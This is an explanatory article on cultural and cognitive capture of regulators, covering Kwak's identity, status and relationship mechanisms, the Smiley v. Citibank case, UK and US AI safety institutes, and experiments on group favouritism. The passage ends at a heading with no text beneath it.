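# Cultural and cognitive capture: how regulators come to share the outlook of the industries they oversee

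## Regulators, supervisors and the idea of capture

Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry. Most accounts explain it by what officials stand to gain, such as money, a bigger budget or a later job. "Cultural capture" and "cognitive capture" refer to a different claim, that officials can come to favour an industry because they share its training, admire its people, move in its circles and adopt its worldview, even when nobody pays, threatens or deceives them. The idea spread after the 2008 financial crisis. People now raise it about AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and whose staff often come from the same research community as the companies they test.

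### Writing rules and supervising firms

A regulator is a public body to which a legislature gives power over part of the economy. The legislature cannot monitor everything the regulator does, and their goals never match exactly. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, a Georgetown Law article, presents this as one explanation of how capture arises.

Regulators use some of their power to write rules. In the United States an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule that binds every firm of the relevant kind. Outsiders can follow each step. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the primary federal regulator of national banks, proposed two rules that would let federal law override more state law. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that the OCC received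 more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules. The OCC changed some details and kept the core.

Supervision means examining particular firms. A supervisor reads a bank's books, questions its managers and decides whether a weakness is serious, whether to demand a remedy and how long to wait for one. The law sets limits but seldom determines whether a loan portfolio is too risky or the management's explanation is good enough. Supervisors make such judgements daily, mostly in confidence, and a decision to let something pass may leave no document for anyone to challenge.

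Kwak gives two American examples from the years before the crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, let IndyMac Bancorp backdate capital infusions, so that the bank looked sounder than it was and avoided extra restrictions. The Federal Reserve chose not to examine nonbank mortgage lenders for breaches of consumer protection law. Neither decision changed any rule. Many agencies both write rules and supervise firms, and leniency in one role can compound leniency in the other. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote a rule allowing major investment banks to calculate their capital with their own internal models. In exchange it got new powers to oversee the banks, but by Kwak's account it left those powers essentially unused.

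### What counts as capture

It is easy to accuse a regulator of capture when one dislikes its decisions, and many people did so after 2008. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) tried to make the charge harder to bring. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation, "in law or application", moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition covers supervision as well as rule-writing, but excludes a single favour.

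They derive a standard of proof from the definition. The accuser must first say what the public interest was, specifically enough that someone else could show the account is wrong. Second, the accuser must give evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry. Third, the accuser must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter later suggested one practical way to apply the standard in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation. He proposed taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and looking for policy that serves the industry over the intent of those statutes.

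Very few accusations of capture meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that such a high standard may exclude some real cases, but they use it because they believe false diagnoses are far more common than missed ones.

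The condition about intent is a problem for the idea of cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit. Suppose that bank examiners and bankers think alike because they took the same courses from the same professors, and that no bank arranged this. Under the 2014 definition this is not capture, however badly the public fares. Those who want to call it capture have to drop the condition about intent and use the word for repeated steering toward the industry, whatever its cause. This looser sense is easier to satisfy, but it requires them to show that the industry didn't win on the merits, since it may sometimes have the better argument.

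Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity at all, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. For example, a hypothetical rule might have a net benefit to the public of 100 if officials applied it well. Capture is weak if industry pressure reduces that benefit to 60, and strong if it reduces it to minus 20. Motive doesn't affect the classification, so an agency whose staff cared only for the industry could still be weakly captured if its rules left the public better off on balance. At the end of the volume, Moss and Carpenter guess that weak capture affects most regulatory systems, perhaps all, and that strong capture is far rarer. If they are right, a finding of capture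 is usually a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

The older theory was more pessimistic and explained capture by self-interest. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. Later economists, among them Sam Peltzman, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, built models with several interest groups and with officials who have more than one motive, but Carpenter and Moss find that this literature still centres on the idea that policy is for sale. Kwak lists the usual channels for this kind of capture, known as material capture. Firms can bribe officials. An agency may depend on the firms it oversees for its funds, as did the Office of Thrift Supervision, which seemed to court fee-paying "customers" by promising lax treatment. Firms can support legislators,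 who then put pressure on the agency. And officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

People have also long suspected that regulators come to share the outlook of the industries they oversee. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". His prediction did not depend on bribes or jobs. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view.

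### Smiley v. Citibank

Barbara Smiley, a Californian, held two Citibank credit cards. On one, the bank charged $15 for each month her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. On the other, it charged $6 after 15 days and, if she still hadn't paid by the next due date, a further $15 or 0.65% of the balance, whichever was greater. In 1992 she sued for herself and other Californian cardholders, arguing that California law forbade such fees. South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, allowed them.

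The case depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest." The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge interest at the rate its home state allows, and since 1978 the Supreme Court had read this as covering customers in other states too. If a late fee was interest, South Dakota's law applied and Smiley had no case.

The California trial court dismissed her suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1994. On 3 March 1995, while the case was pending, the OCC proposed a rule that defined interest to include late fees. California's highest court then sided with the bank, over two dissents, but New Jersey's highest court reached the opposite result in a similar case against Citibank. The OCC adopted its rule on 9 February 1996. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* supported Citibank before the Supreme Court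 and cited the new rule. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia filed in support of Smiley, and 14 states filed in support of the bank.

In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Citibank on 3 June 1996. The Court relied on a doctrine, which it abandoned in 2024, that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Smiley had objected that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) seemed to have written the rule because of lawsuits like hers, in which it was backing the banks. The justices called the rule's origin in litigation "irrelevant" because the OCC had followed the full procedure of public notice and comment.

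Kwak reads the decision as allowing an agency to sway a pending case in favour of the companies it supervises. That fairly describes what the law then allowed, but the episode is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. Citibank had already won twice before the OCC proposed the rule. The OCC maintained that the rule restated its existing position, and the Court found no change of official policy, although a 1964 letter from the Comptroller had listed late charges among fees that were not properly interest.

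There was also a reasonable argument that the rule helped borrowers. A bank that doesn't have to comply with fifty sets of fee restrictions has lower costs, and competition may lead it to pass the savings on to customers. If it can charge late fees, it doesn't have to recover that money by charging everyone a higher interest rate. Critics reply that some card businesses depend on keeping people in debt and collecting fees from them. An honest official could have supported or opposed the rule or, as Kwak concedes, could have decided the question on the statute's wording alone.

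Kwak bases his case on a series of decisions, because one defensible decision proves very little. Over roughly two decades, the Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business, four banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements on complex financial products, and the OCC repeatedly overrode state law. Supporters argued that freer markets would make credit cheaper and more plentiful. Several of the policies met vigorous opposition at the time, but the financial sector generally got the policies it wanted.

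Officials who kept reaching conclusions that suited the industry may have been sincere. Perhaps the industry's arguments were the better ones on the evidence then available; Kwak himself warns that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy. Hindsight may also exaggerate the pattern, since writers looking for the causes of a crisis pick out the decisions that went wrong. Kwak suggests that officials do act on their beliefs, but that group identity, status and personal relationships help to form those beliefs, and that an industry can use all three to shape what officials believe.

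### AI safety institutes

The same question now comes up about bodies with far less legal power than the OCC. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the UK government, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and describes its job as testing leading AI systems before and after release. Its researchers measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, how well the safeguards against misuse hold up, whether the model behaves as its makers intend, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. The institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

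The results go to policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and to frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), which can use them to fix problems. The institute also supplies judgement. In November 2026 it advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This makes its work closer to a bank supervisor's than to a rule-writer's, although a supervisor can usually rely on legal powers.

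Britain's AI Safety Institute is not a regulator, according to its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). It will not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. It sees models before release because companies agree to show them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would submit its latest models to the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) attributes the interruption to a White House request that American agencies finish their own reviews first. The institute regained access after 17 days.

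The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These allow the government to test models before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the aims include "voluntary product improvements". Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain.

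British law may yet change. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps for the government to close, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. But on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing. He warned that if Britain legislated alone it could lose access to technology that companies develop overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

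## What cultural capture means and how to tell it from its rivals

Writers on regulation have at least four names for the idea that officials can come to share an industry's view without being bought: cognitive, cultural, social and deep capture. Many use the names interchangeably. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, for example, gives "cognitive capture" as another name for what Kwak describes. The meanings overlap but differ slightly, and the differences affect what evidence someone alleging capture would need.

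### The four terms

The economist Willem Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, used "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversee. He was writing for a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, a year into the financial crisis, and his main example was the Federal Reserve. Special interests achieve this control, he wrote, without buying, blackmailing or bribing anyone. Buiter preferred to explain capture through social psychology and the behaviour of small groups, though he left the exact mechanism open. Economists usually explain it by the fact that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a public whose members each have little at stake. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, later used "cognitive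 capture" more narrowly, for supervisors' tendency to solve problems together with a firm when they should be enforcing the rules.

Kwak tried to explain how cultural capture works. He and the economist Simon Johnson had touched on the idea in *13 Bankers*, their 2010 book about Wall Street's political power, and he developed it in a law school paper that became his 2014 chapter. Kwak calls the phenomenon cultural because it works through unstated shared understandings, and capture because it can produce the same decisions as ordinary capture. He proposes three mechanisms. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), or people they know socially (relationships).

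The three often occur together. Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street investment bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. But each can also occur alone. The employee might firmly see himself as a civil servant, opposed to the interests the lawyer represents, and still run into her every week at the school gate.

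None of the three mechanisms should work on an official who calculated his own advantage or chose policies purely by weighing reasons. Later sections examine the experiments suggesting that the mechanisms work on most people. Cultural capture is a way an official comes to hold a belief, while Buiter's cognitive capture is the state of holding the industry's beliefs and aims. An official could reach that state in some other way, such as by reading only the industry's documents for ten years.

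"Social capture" is a narrower term. Steven Davidoff used it in a June 2010 New York Times column to describe regulators whose decisions reflect who is in their social networks. He wrote that they may think they are doing their best, but "their worldview is affected by the people they ...". This corresponds to Kwak's third mechanism but not the other two. Because the term is narrow, researchers can measure what it refers to. *Beyond the revolving door* (2017), a study of financial regulators and the groups that lobby them, treats social distance as a quantity that network analysis can estimate.

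"Deep capture" is the oldest and by far the broadest of the four terms. In *The Situation*, the legal scholars Hanson and Yosifon (2003) define it as the disproportionate and self-serving influence that powerful groups tend to have over anything that helps them keep and extend their power, whether outside people or inside their heads. This includes institutions and beliefs that seem independent and freely chosen. They use "shallow capture" for Stigler's theory, in which an industry gets its way by appealing to officials' self-interest.

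Hanson and Yosifon illustrate the difference with Galileo. The Inquisition threatened him into renouncing the view that the Earth moves, and that pressure is easy to see in hindsight. But most Catholic astronomers then sincerely believed that the Earth stood still. They had learned it in seminary as part of a larger set of truths, and the society around them kept confirming it. Hanson and Yosifon consider them deeply captured, and think that in modern America large corporations have the means and motive to capture people this way. They therefore argue that a regulator who acts on her ideology may still be captured.

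They are right that sincerity is no evidence of where a belief came from. But deep capture is so broad a concept that almost any belief that suits the powerful fits it. Showing that a particular agency is captured requires evidence that would look different if its staff had formed their views independently, and the concept offers little help in finding it. Kwak's mechanisms are more useful because they imply that an official will respond differently to the same argument depending on who makes it.

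### Rival explanations

An official who sides with a bank may be culturally captured, but may also be taking bribes or hoping for a job. Kwak treats these material inducements and cultural influence as alternatives that an industry can choose between. Bribes are the simplest and surest method where they are legal, but cultural influence becomes more important as the law and public scrutiny close off bribery and similar inducements. If so, an agency with strict anti-corruption rules isn't necessarily safe from capture.

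The official may also depend on the industry for facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for a tactic in which an interest group swamps an agency with complex material, exploiting the requirement in American administrative law that agencies take every submission into account. Another legal scholar, Nicholas Bagley, pointed out that an agency acting in good faith may be unable to check what firms tell it, or may come to see the world as the firms do. These are different problems, but the first can lead to the second. Kwak expects an official with too much to read to rely on how much she trusts the person speaking.

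Regulators have to depend on firms to some extent. *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, a report from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argues that regulators can't do their work without frequent contact with firms, and that it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. Most of the people interviewed for the report did not regard capture as a persistent or harmful feature of regulation. The association is hardly neutral, but its point about contact is sound, because a supervisor who never spoke to a bank would know very little about it.

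Another rival explanation is honest persuasion. Firms put forward arguments and evidence, some of them good, and an official who accepts a good argument is doing her job. Finally, she may have arrived with a view of markets that happens to suit the industry. Kwak, in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of writing his paper was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". American presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had openly favoured deregulation long before they took office and did not need cultural influence to persuade them.

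### Four "what if" tests

Four hypothetical questions help to separate these explanations. Each changes one thing about the official's situation and leaves the rest as it was.

The job test is whether a regulator would decide differently if she could never work for the industry. The messenger test is whether she would decide differently if someone else made the same argument, word for word. The data test is what would happen if an independent source gave her, in readable form, any important facts the industry had withheld or buried. The bidding test is whether she would switch sides if a group that wanted the opposite decision offered her more money or a better job.

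| Why the official sides with the bank | Job prospects vanish | Different messenger | Missing data supplied | Rival offers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe | No change | No change | No change | Changes |
| Hope of a job | Changes | No change | No change | Changes |
| Dependence on the bank's information | No change | No change | Changes | No change |
| Honest persuasion | No change | No change | Nothing important is missing | No change |
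| Prior ideology | No change | No change | Little or no change | No change |
| Cultural capture | No change | Changes | Changes less than it should | No change |

The messenger test matters most because only cultural capture predicts that an official's response to the same argument will change with the person making it. But the test is easy to misapply. A sensible official gives more weight to a speaker who knows the subject and has been right before, so one who is persuaded by a professor of finance but not by a passer-by may simply be judging reliability well. The messengers in the test have to be equally expert and honest, and differ only in things that have no bearing on whether the argument is true, such as their wealth, where they went to school or whether they share friends with the official.

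The data test shows how close informational capture is to honest persuasion. In both cases the official follows the evidence she has, but under informational capture the industry has filtered that evidence. An ideologue would probably find a way to keep her opinion despite the new facts. An official under cultural capture would take them in, but would be too ready to accept the bank's explanation of them.

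A more serious difficulty is that the messenger test's result depends on when it is applied. Suppose an official spent her first five years at an agency absorbing the opinions of bankers she admired. By the tenth year the opinions are her own, and she would hold them no matter who presented them. The test now gives the same result for her as for someone who brought the same ideology from university. It can detect cultural capture while it is happening, but not the finished state that Buiter described. To detect that, an investigator would have to examine the years in which the official formed her views.

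Regulators can also have mixed motives. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepts that critics have a point when they ask how anyone could prove his theory, and says that regulatory decisions are always "overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than they need. An official might both hope for a job at a bank and admire its managers. If the job disappears, her admiration is enough to keep her lenient. If a stranger, rather than the managers, makes the bank's argument, her hope of a job is enough. Removing either influence alone changes nothing, so a test would have to remove both to reveal their effect.

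Kwak suggests that cultural capture can also make it easier for officials to pursue their own interests without noticing. An official who sees her job as protecting ordinary people, and who believes that banks harm them, will feel uncomfortable siding with a bank for the sake of her career. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, the discomfort goes away.

In his 2016 post, Kwak cites an e-mail as an example of sympathy without job-seeking. In it, a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission referred to "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for defendants in securities cases as a class, and argues that it helps to explain why the agency did not bring a broader case against Goldman Sachs. The e-mail can't establish that, because the agency may have thought it would lose the broader case. Kwak says he couldn't judge this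 from what he had seen. A messenger test would require a similar case with less familiar defendants and equally strong evidence.

Elections are another rival explanation for lenient regulation, one that the four tests do not identify. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on mine safety in the United States. Critics of the mine safety agency see a captured regulator that neglects prevention, gets tough for a while after each accident and then relaxes. Gordon and Hafer think the agency follows the political climate, so its leniency could be "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". One could tell the two apart by checking whether enforcement rose and fell with changes of government.

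### Five bank examiners

Suppose five examiners each review a bank that has lent $2 billion to property developers. Each bank proposes to set aside $40 million, or 2%, to cover loans that go bad. A stricter assessment would put the figure at $100 million, but all five examiners accept the $40 million.

Ruth's decision is an example of material capture because she made it in the hope that the bank would hire her. She would demand the full $100 million if a new law barred examiners from ever working for banks, or if an opponent of the bank offered her a better post. She also likes the bank's managers, but that isn't why she decided as she did.

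Omar's case is an example of informational capture. He has no plans to leave. The bank sent him 3,000 pages, and he missed the passage showing that it had quietly given a third of the developers more time to repay. If an independent auditor sent him a one-page summary, he would change his mind the same day.

Clara admires the bank's head of risk, who went to her university and reminds her of it to win her favor. A month earlier, the manager of a small rural bank made the same argument to her about similar loans, with equally good figures, but she insisted on the higher reserve. This is cultural capture as Kwak describes it, and neither a ban on industry jobs nor a better offer would have changed either decision.

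Daniel went to the same university as the head of risk, and they play tennis together. But he read the loan files himself, including the part about the extra time to repay, and found enough collateral to justify $40 million. He would have accepted that figure from a stranger. Daniel agrees with the industry and is right, so he has not been lenient. An investigator who judged him only by his friendships would wrongly accuse him.

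A decision made for a bad reason can also be harmless. If Clara's bank had really needed only $40 million, her decision would not have harmed the public.

Nobody in the industry has ever tried to influence Ines. She hasn't met the bank's managers, and she decided from the file. But she studied finance with people who became bankers, and she still thinks of them as her sort of people. She trusts a bank's memo more than she would trust an identical memo from a consumer group, so her result on the messenger test is the same as Clara's.

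### Influence without intent

Most accounts would allow that an agency full of Claras could be captured. Carpenter and Moss would not count an agency full of Ineses as captured, because they require intent. They require it because an industry can also gain from a regulator's decisions through coincidence, mistakes, bureaucratic drift, or a policy that serves the public and happens to suit firms. They don't accept a motive in place of evidence of intent either. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the death. The police would want to talk to the son, but the argument wouldn't be enough to convict him.

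Clara can be captured without knowing it, even if the firm acted deliberately. The firm's intent and the official's awareness are separate, though easily confused. Carpenter and Moss require the firm to have acted deliberately, but they accept that an official under cultural capture may not fully realise what has happened to her. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, likewise describes captured regulators as moved "consciously or not" by a desire to help the firms they oversee.

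Kwak concedes that cultural capture is "not necessarily capture as strictly defined in this volume". In his account, it is one way strict capture can come about, as when an industry sets out to make regulators identify with it and they then mistake its interests for the public's. But the same influences also operate where the industry's position is a reasonable view of the public interest, and where they tilt a decision without controlling it. Cultural capture can therefore fall short of the strict definition even when a firm has acted deliberately, because nobody can show that the public lost.

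His statements differ on whether interest groups pursue cultural capture deliberately. He writes in the chapter that readers should not doubt that sophisticated interest groups are doing what they can to achieve it. In an interview with ProMarket, however, he called it "an outcome more than a strategy", a natural side effect of how business is done, and "not conspiratorial". He thought a lobbyist who read his chapter might decide to exploit the effect, and that some firms might already be doing so.

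These positions are compatible if some influence is deliberate and some is not. Kwak, who spent more than a decade in business, recalled that before calling on a large company, he and his colleagues would look for as many social connections as they could find. In December 2010, while the Federal Communications Commission was writing rules on the management of internet traffic, the telephone company AT&T sent the agency 1,530 cupcakes. The gift is good evidence that AT&T was trying to please the agency, but not that it changed anybody's mind.

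The word "capture" can reasonably be used even when nobody intended the result. Depositors and taxpayers lose as much from Ines's leniency as from Clara's, and a government that worried only about deliberate influence would not address cases like Ines's. The objection is that "capture" implies a captor, so using the word for Ines's agency blames banks for something they did not do. It may also suggest the wrong remedy, since tighter lobbying rules would not affect an examiner whom no one has lobbied.

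The looser definition, which does not require intent, covers Ines's agency if its leniency is a pattern that harms the public. A single decision to accept $40 million does not meet either definition, whether Clara or Ines made it.

### Can anyone outbid it?

Kwak argues that cultural capture may be harder to protect against than material capture. An official who sides with banks for her own gain would switch sides for a better offer, so in principle the other side can win her back. But an official who holds an opinion partly because it gives her status, or because her group holds it, finds it hard to see where the opinion came from. A better offer won't change her mind, and argument may not either, because she believes argument is what convinced her in the first place. Kwak calls such choices "sticky". He thinks cultural capture may be less reliable for an industry than material capture,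 but can give a lasting advantage to an industry able to use it.

He infers this from how the mechanisms are supposed to work and doesn't measure how long either kind of capture lasts. The comparison also understates how long material capture can last. Consumers could in theory outbid a bank for an official's loyalty, but there are millions of them, each with a few dollars at stake, and they very rarely organise to make an offer.

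An influence that money can't outbid may still fade, because prestige can collapse. In the ProMarket interview, Kwak said he suspected that cultural capture had become somewhat less common since the financial crisis, because people had grown more cynical about finance and regulators had been badly embarrassed. He expected this decline to be temporary and to wear off as memories of the crisis faded. A rival influence can also offer officials a different group to belong to. Kwak mentions the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which many people join because they believe in the agency's mission and see the industry's interests as different from their own.

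Buiter was more pessimistic and made no such distinction between kinds of capture. He wrote that few regulators have permanently escaped capture, whatever the mechanism.

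## Identity and status: seeing the industry as one's own group, or as one's betters

Two of Kwak's mechanisms, identity and status, rest on the claim that people treat others better, and believe them more readily, when the others belong to their own group or rank above them. Psychologists and economists have tested this claim mostly on students and soldiers playing games for money. A few researchers have tested it on people whose job is to check up on others.

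### Experiments with arbitrary groups

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel developed social identity theory in the 1970s. He defined a person's social identity as the part of her self-image that comes from knowing she belongs to a group, together with "the value and emotional significance attached to that membership". A bank examiner may be a civil servant, an economist and a former banker, and according to the theory, the membership that stands out most in a given situation influences her most. When she thinks of bankers as "we", she tends to take on whatever she regards as typical of bankers.

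Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour a group. In the early 1970s he and his colleagues sorted schoolboys in Bristol into groups, supposedly by their taste in abstract painting. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. No boy could give himself anything, yet most favoured their own group. Psychologists call these "minimal groups". They are useful because friendship, gratitude and shared interests cannot explain the favouritism.

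Chen and Li (2008) later used the same method to measure the strength of the effect in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, creating groups in a laboratory and having their members play games for money. When the other player came from their own group, players who were ahead showed 47% more concern for that player's payoff, and players who were behind showed 93% less envy. Players were also 19% more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour.

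The difference was smaller for punishment, the behaviour closest to a supervisor's work. Participants were 13% less likely to punish a member of their own group for misbehaviour. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge wrongdoers from their own group more gently than those from outside it, and sometimes people judge both equally harshly. The evidence that people are kinder to their own group is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are lenient when its members misbehave.

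Members of a minimal group have no history together, unlike an examiner and the bankers she used to work with. Researchers could study real groups in the Swiss Army because it assigned trainee officers to platoons at random for four weeks. *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (Götte, Huffman and Meier, 2006) reports an experiment in which the officers played a prisoner's dilemma in the third week. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating when the other does. Officers cooperated more with members of their own platoon. The game measured cooperation, although Kwak describes the result as one about trust.

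In some rounds, a third officer could punish the players. These third officers were more willing to enforce cooperation when it protected someone from their own platoon, but they did not punish outsiders out of spite. If regulators behave in the same way, an examiner could favour bankers without hostility towards their customers. She might also react more strongly when someone wrongs a bank than when a bank wrongs someone else.

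Goette, Huffman and Meier compared groups with real social ties to groups defined by arbitrary labels. People favoured their own group when cooperating in both cases, but more strongly when the ties were real. In experiments with 525 Swiss officers, competition between groups made people cooperate still more within their own (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010, *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*). A supervisor who thinks of her country's banks as competing with foreign ones might favour them in a similar way, though the experiments did not test this.

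These results are averages and may hide large differences between people. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue that favouritism may depend more on a person's general tendency to think in groups than on the particular groups involved. If so, two examiners with the same career in banking could respond to bankers quite differently, and nobody could tell from their CVs which was more biased.

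The evidence is weaker on whether a passing reminder can change which identity guides someone's behaviour. Kwak cites a 1999 study by Margaret Shih and colleagues, in which Asian-American women did better or worse on a mathematics test depending on whether the researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex, a technique called priming. In 2014, Gibson, Losee and Vitiello, and separately Moon and Roeder, repeated the study with larger samples. Neither team found the effect in its full sample, although Gibson's team found it among women who knew the stereotypes. Many other priming studies from that period have also replicated poorly.

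This weakens only a small part of Kwak's argument. He uses the priming study to show that people can switch between identities without noticing. If they can't, a banker who mentions an examiner's old university may influence the examiner less than he hopes. But the experiments on minimal groups and platoons used no hidden cues, since participants knew which group everyone belonged to, and an examiner who spent ten years in banking likewise doesn't need a subtle reminder of it.

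### The cost of breaking a group's norm

In 2000 the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity to the standard economic model of choice. In their model, as Kwak summarises it, the satisfaction a person gets from her identity depends on her group's status, how closely she resembles its ideal member, and how well behaviour matches what she expects of the group. Breaking the group's norm therefore reduces that satisfaction even if nobody finds out. Akerlof and Kranton used the idea to explain why employees who see themselves as company insiders work harder than their pay alone would lead them to.

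A small example shows how such a cost could affect supervision. Suppose an examiner can treat a bank with any degree of strictness from 0 to 10, and believes that 8 is right. She also thinks of herself as a finance person, and people in finance think 4 is reasonable. If she chooses strictness *s*, going against her own judgement costs her (*s* − 8)². Going against the industry's norm costs her *w*(*s* − 4)², where *w* is the weight she gives to being one of them. She chooses *s* to make the total as small as possible:

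(*s* − 8)² + *w*(*s* − 4)²

The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that 2(*s* − 8) + 2*w*(*s* − 4) = 0. Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (8 + 4*w*) / (1 + *w*)

If she doesn't care about belonging to the industry, *w* is 0 and she chooses 8. If she gives the industry's norm as much weight as her own judgement, *w* is 1 and she chooses 6. At *w* = 3 she chooses 5. She never goes below 4, however much she wants to belong.

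Even a weak attachment moves her a little, because squaring makes the penalty for a small departure from her own judgement close to zero. At *w* = 0.1 she chooses about 7.6. When *w* is 1, moving from 8 to 7.5 loses her 0.25 in self-respect but reduces the penalty for defying the industry from 16 to 12.25.

The gradual drift depends on that assumption. If each cost instead rose in proportion to the distance, she would minimise |*s* − 8| + *w*|*s* − 4|. She would stay at 8 as long as *w* was below 1 and drop straight to 4 once it was above 1. An agency with such examiners might look fully independent for years and then suddenly become lenient.

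Suppose she also takes pride in being a supervisor, and thinks a good supervisor would choose 9. With squared costs and equal weights on all three numbers, she chooses their average, (8 + 4 + 9)/3 = 7. Her professional pride undoes only half of the industry's influence, because 9 is one point above her own judgement and 4 is four points below it. To bring her back to 8, the professional norm would need four times the weight of the industry's. If she felt no attachment to the industry and gave the professional norm the same weight as her own judgement, she would choose 8.5, which is stricter than she thinks right.

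The examiner could also have other identities. Coban (2016), in *Taking Identity Seriously*, points out that bankers and regulators are also taxpayers, an identity they share with the rest of society. That identity could add another term to the sum. Identifying with an industry is harmless if the industry's own norm is sound. If people in finance thought 8 was reasonable, the examiner would choose 8 whatever the value of *w*.

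In this example, the examiner knows that 8 is right but settles for less. Kwak makes the stronger claim that identity changes what officials believe. An examiner who had come to believe that 6 was right would feel no conflict, and would still choose 6 even if she stopped caring about belonging to the industry.

### Whom regulators think of as "we"

Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who actually worked for the bank's regulator. The regulator kept a team on site, as the main regulators of large American banks usually do.

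That is only one anecdote, but Kwak gives a more general reason to expect American bank regulators to identify with banks. No federal agency's main job was protecting consumers of financial products until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The Federal Reserve focused mainly on growth and inflation, the deposit insurer on its fund, and the other two banking agencies on the soundness of banks. People who wanted to protect borrowers from banks therefore rarely became bank regulators. Those who did become regulators were more likely to see their job as looking after an efficient financial system.

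Kwak thinks an official's idea of her own role could matter even when she has no special liking for bankers. One argument for late fees, for example, is that they make credit cheaper overall. An official who sees herself as an economically sophisticated guardian of markets will find this argument more appealing than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against big companies, although both may want ordinary people to be better off.

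### The Dutch supervisors

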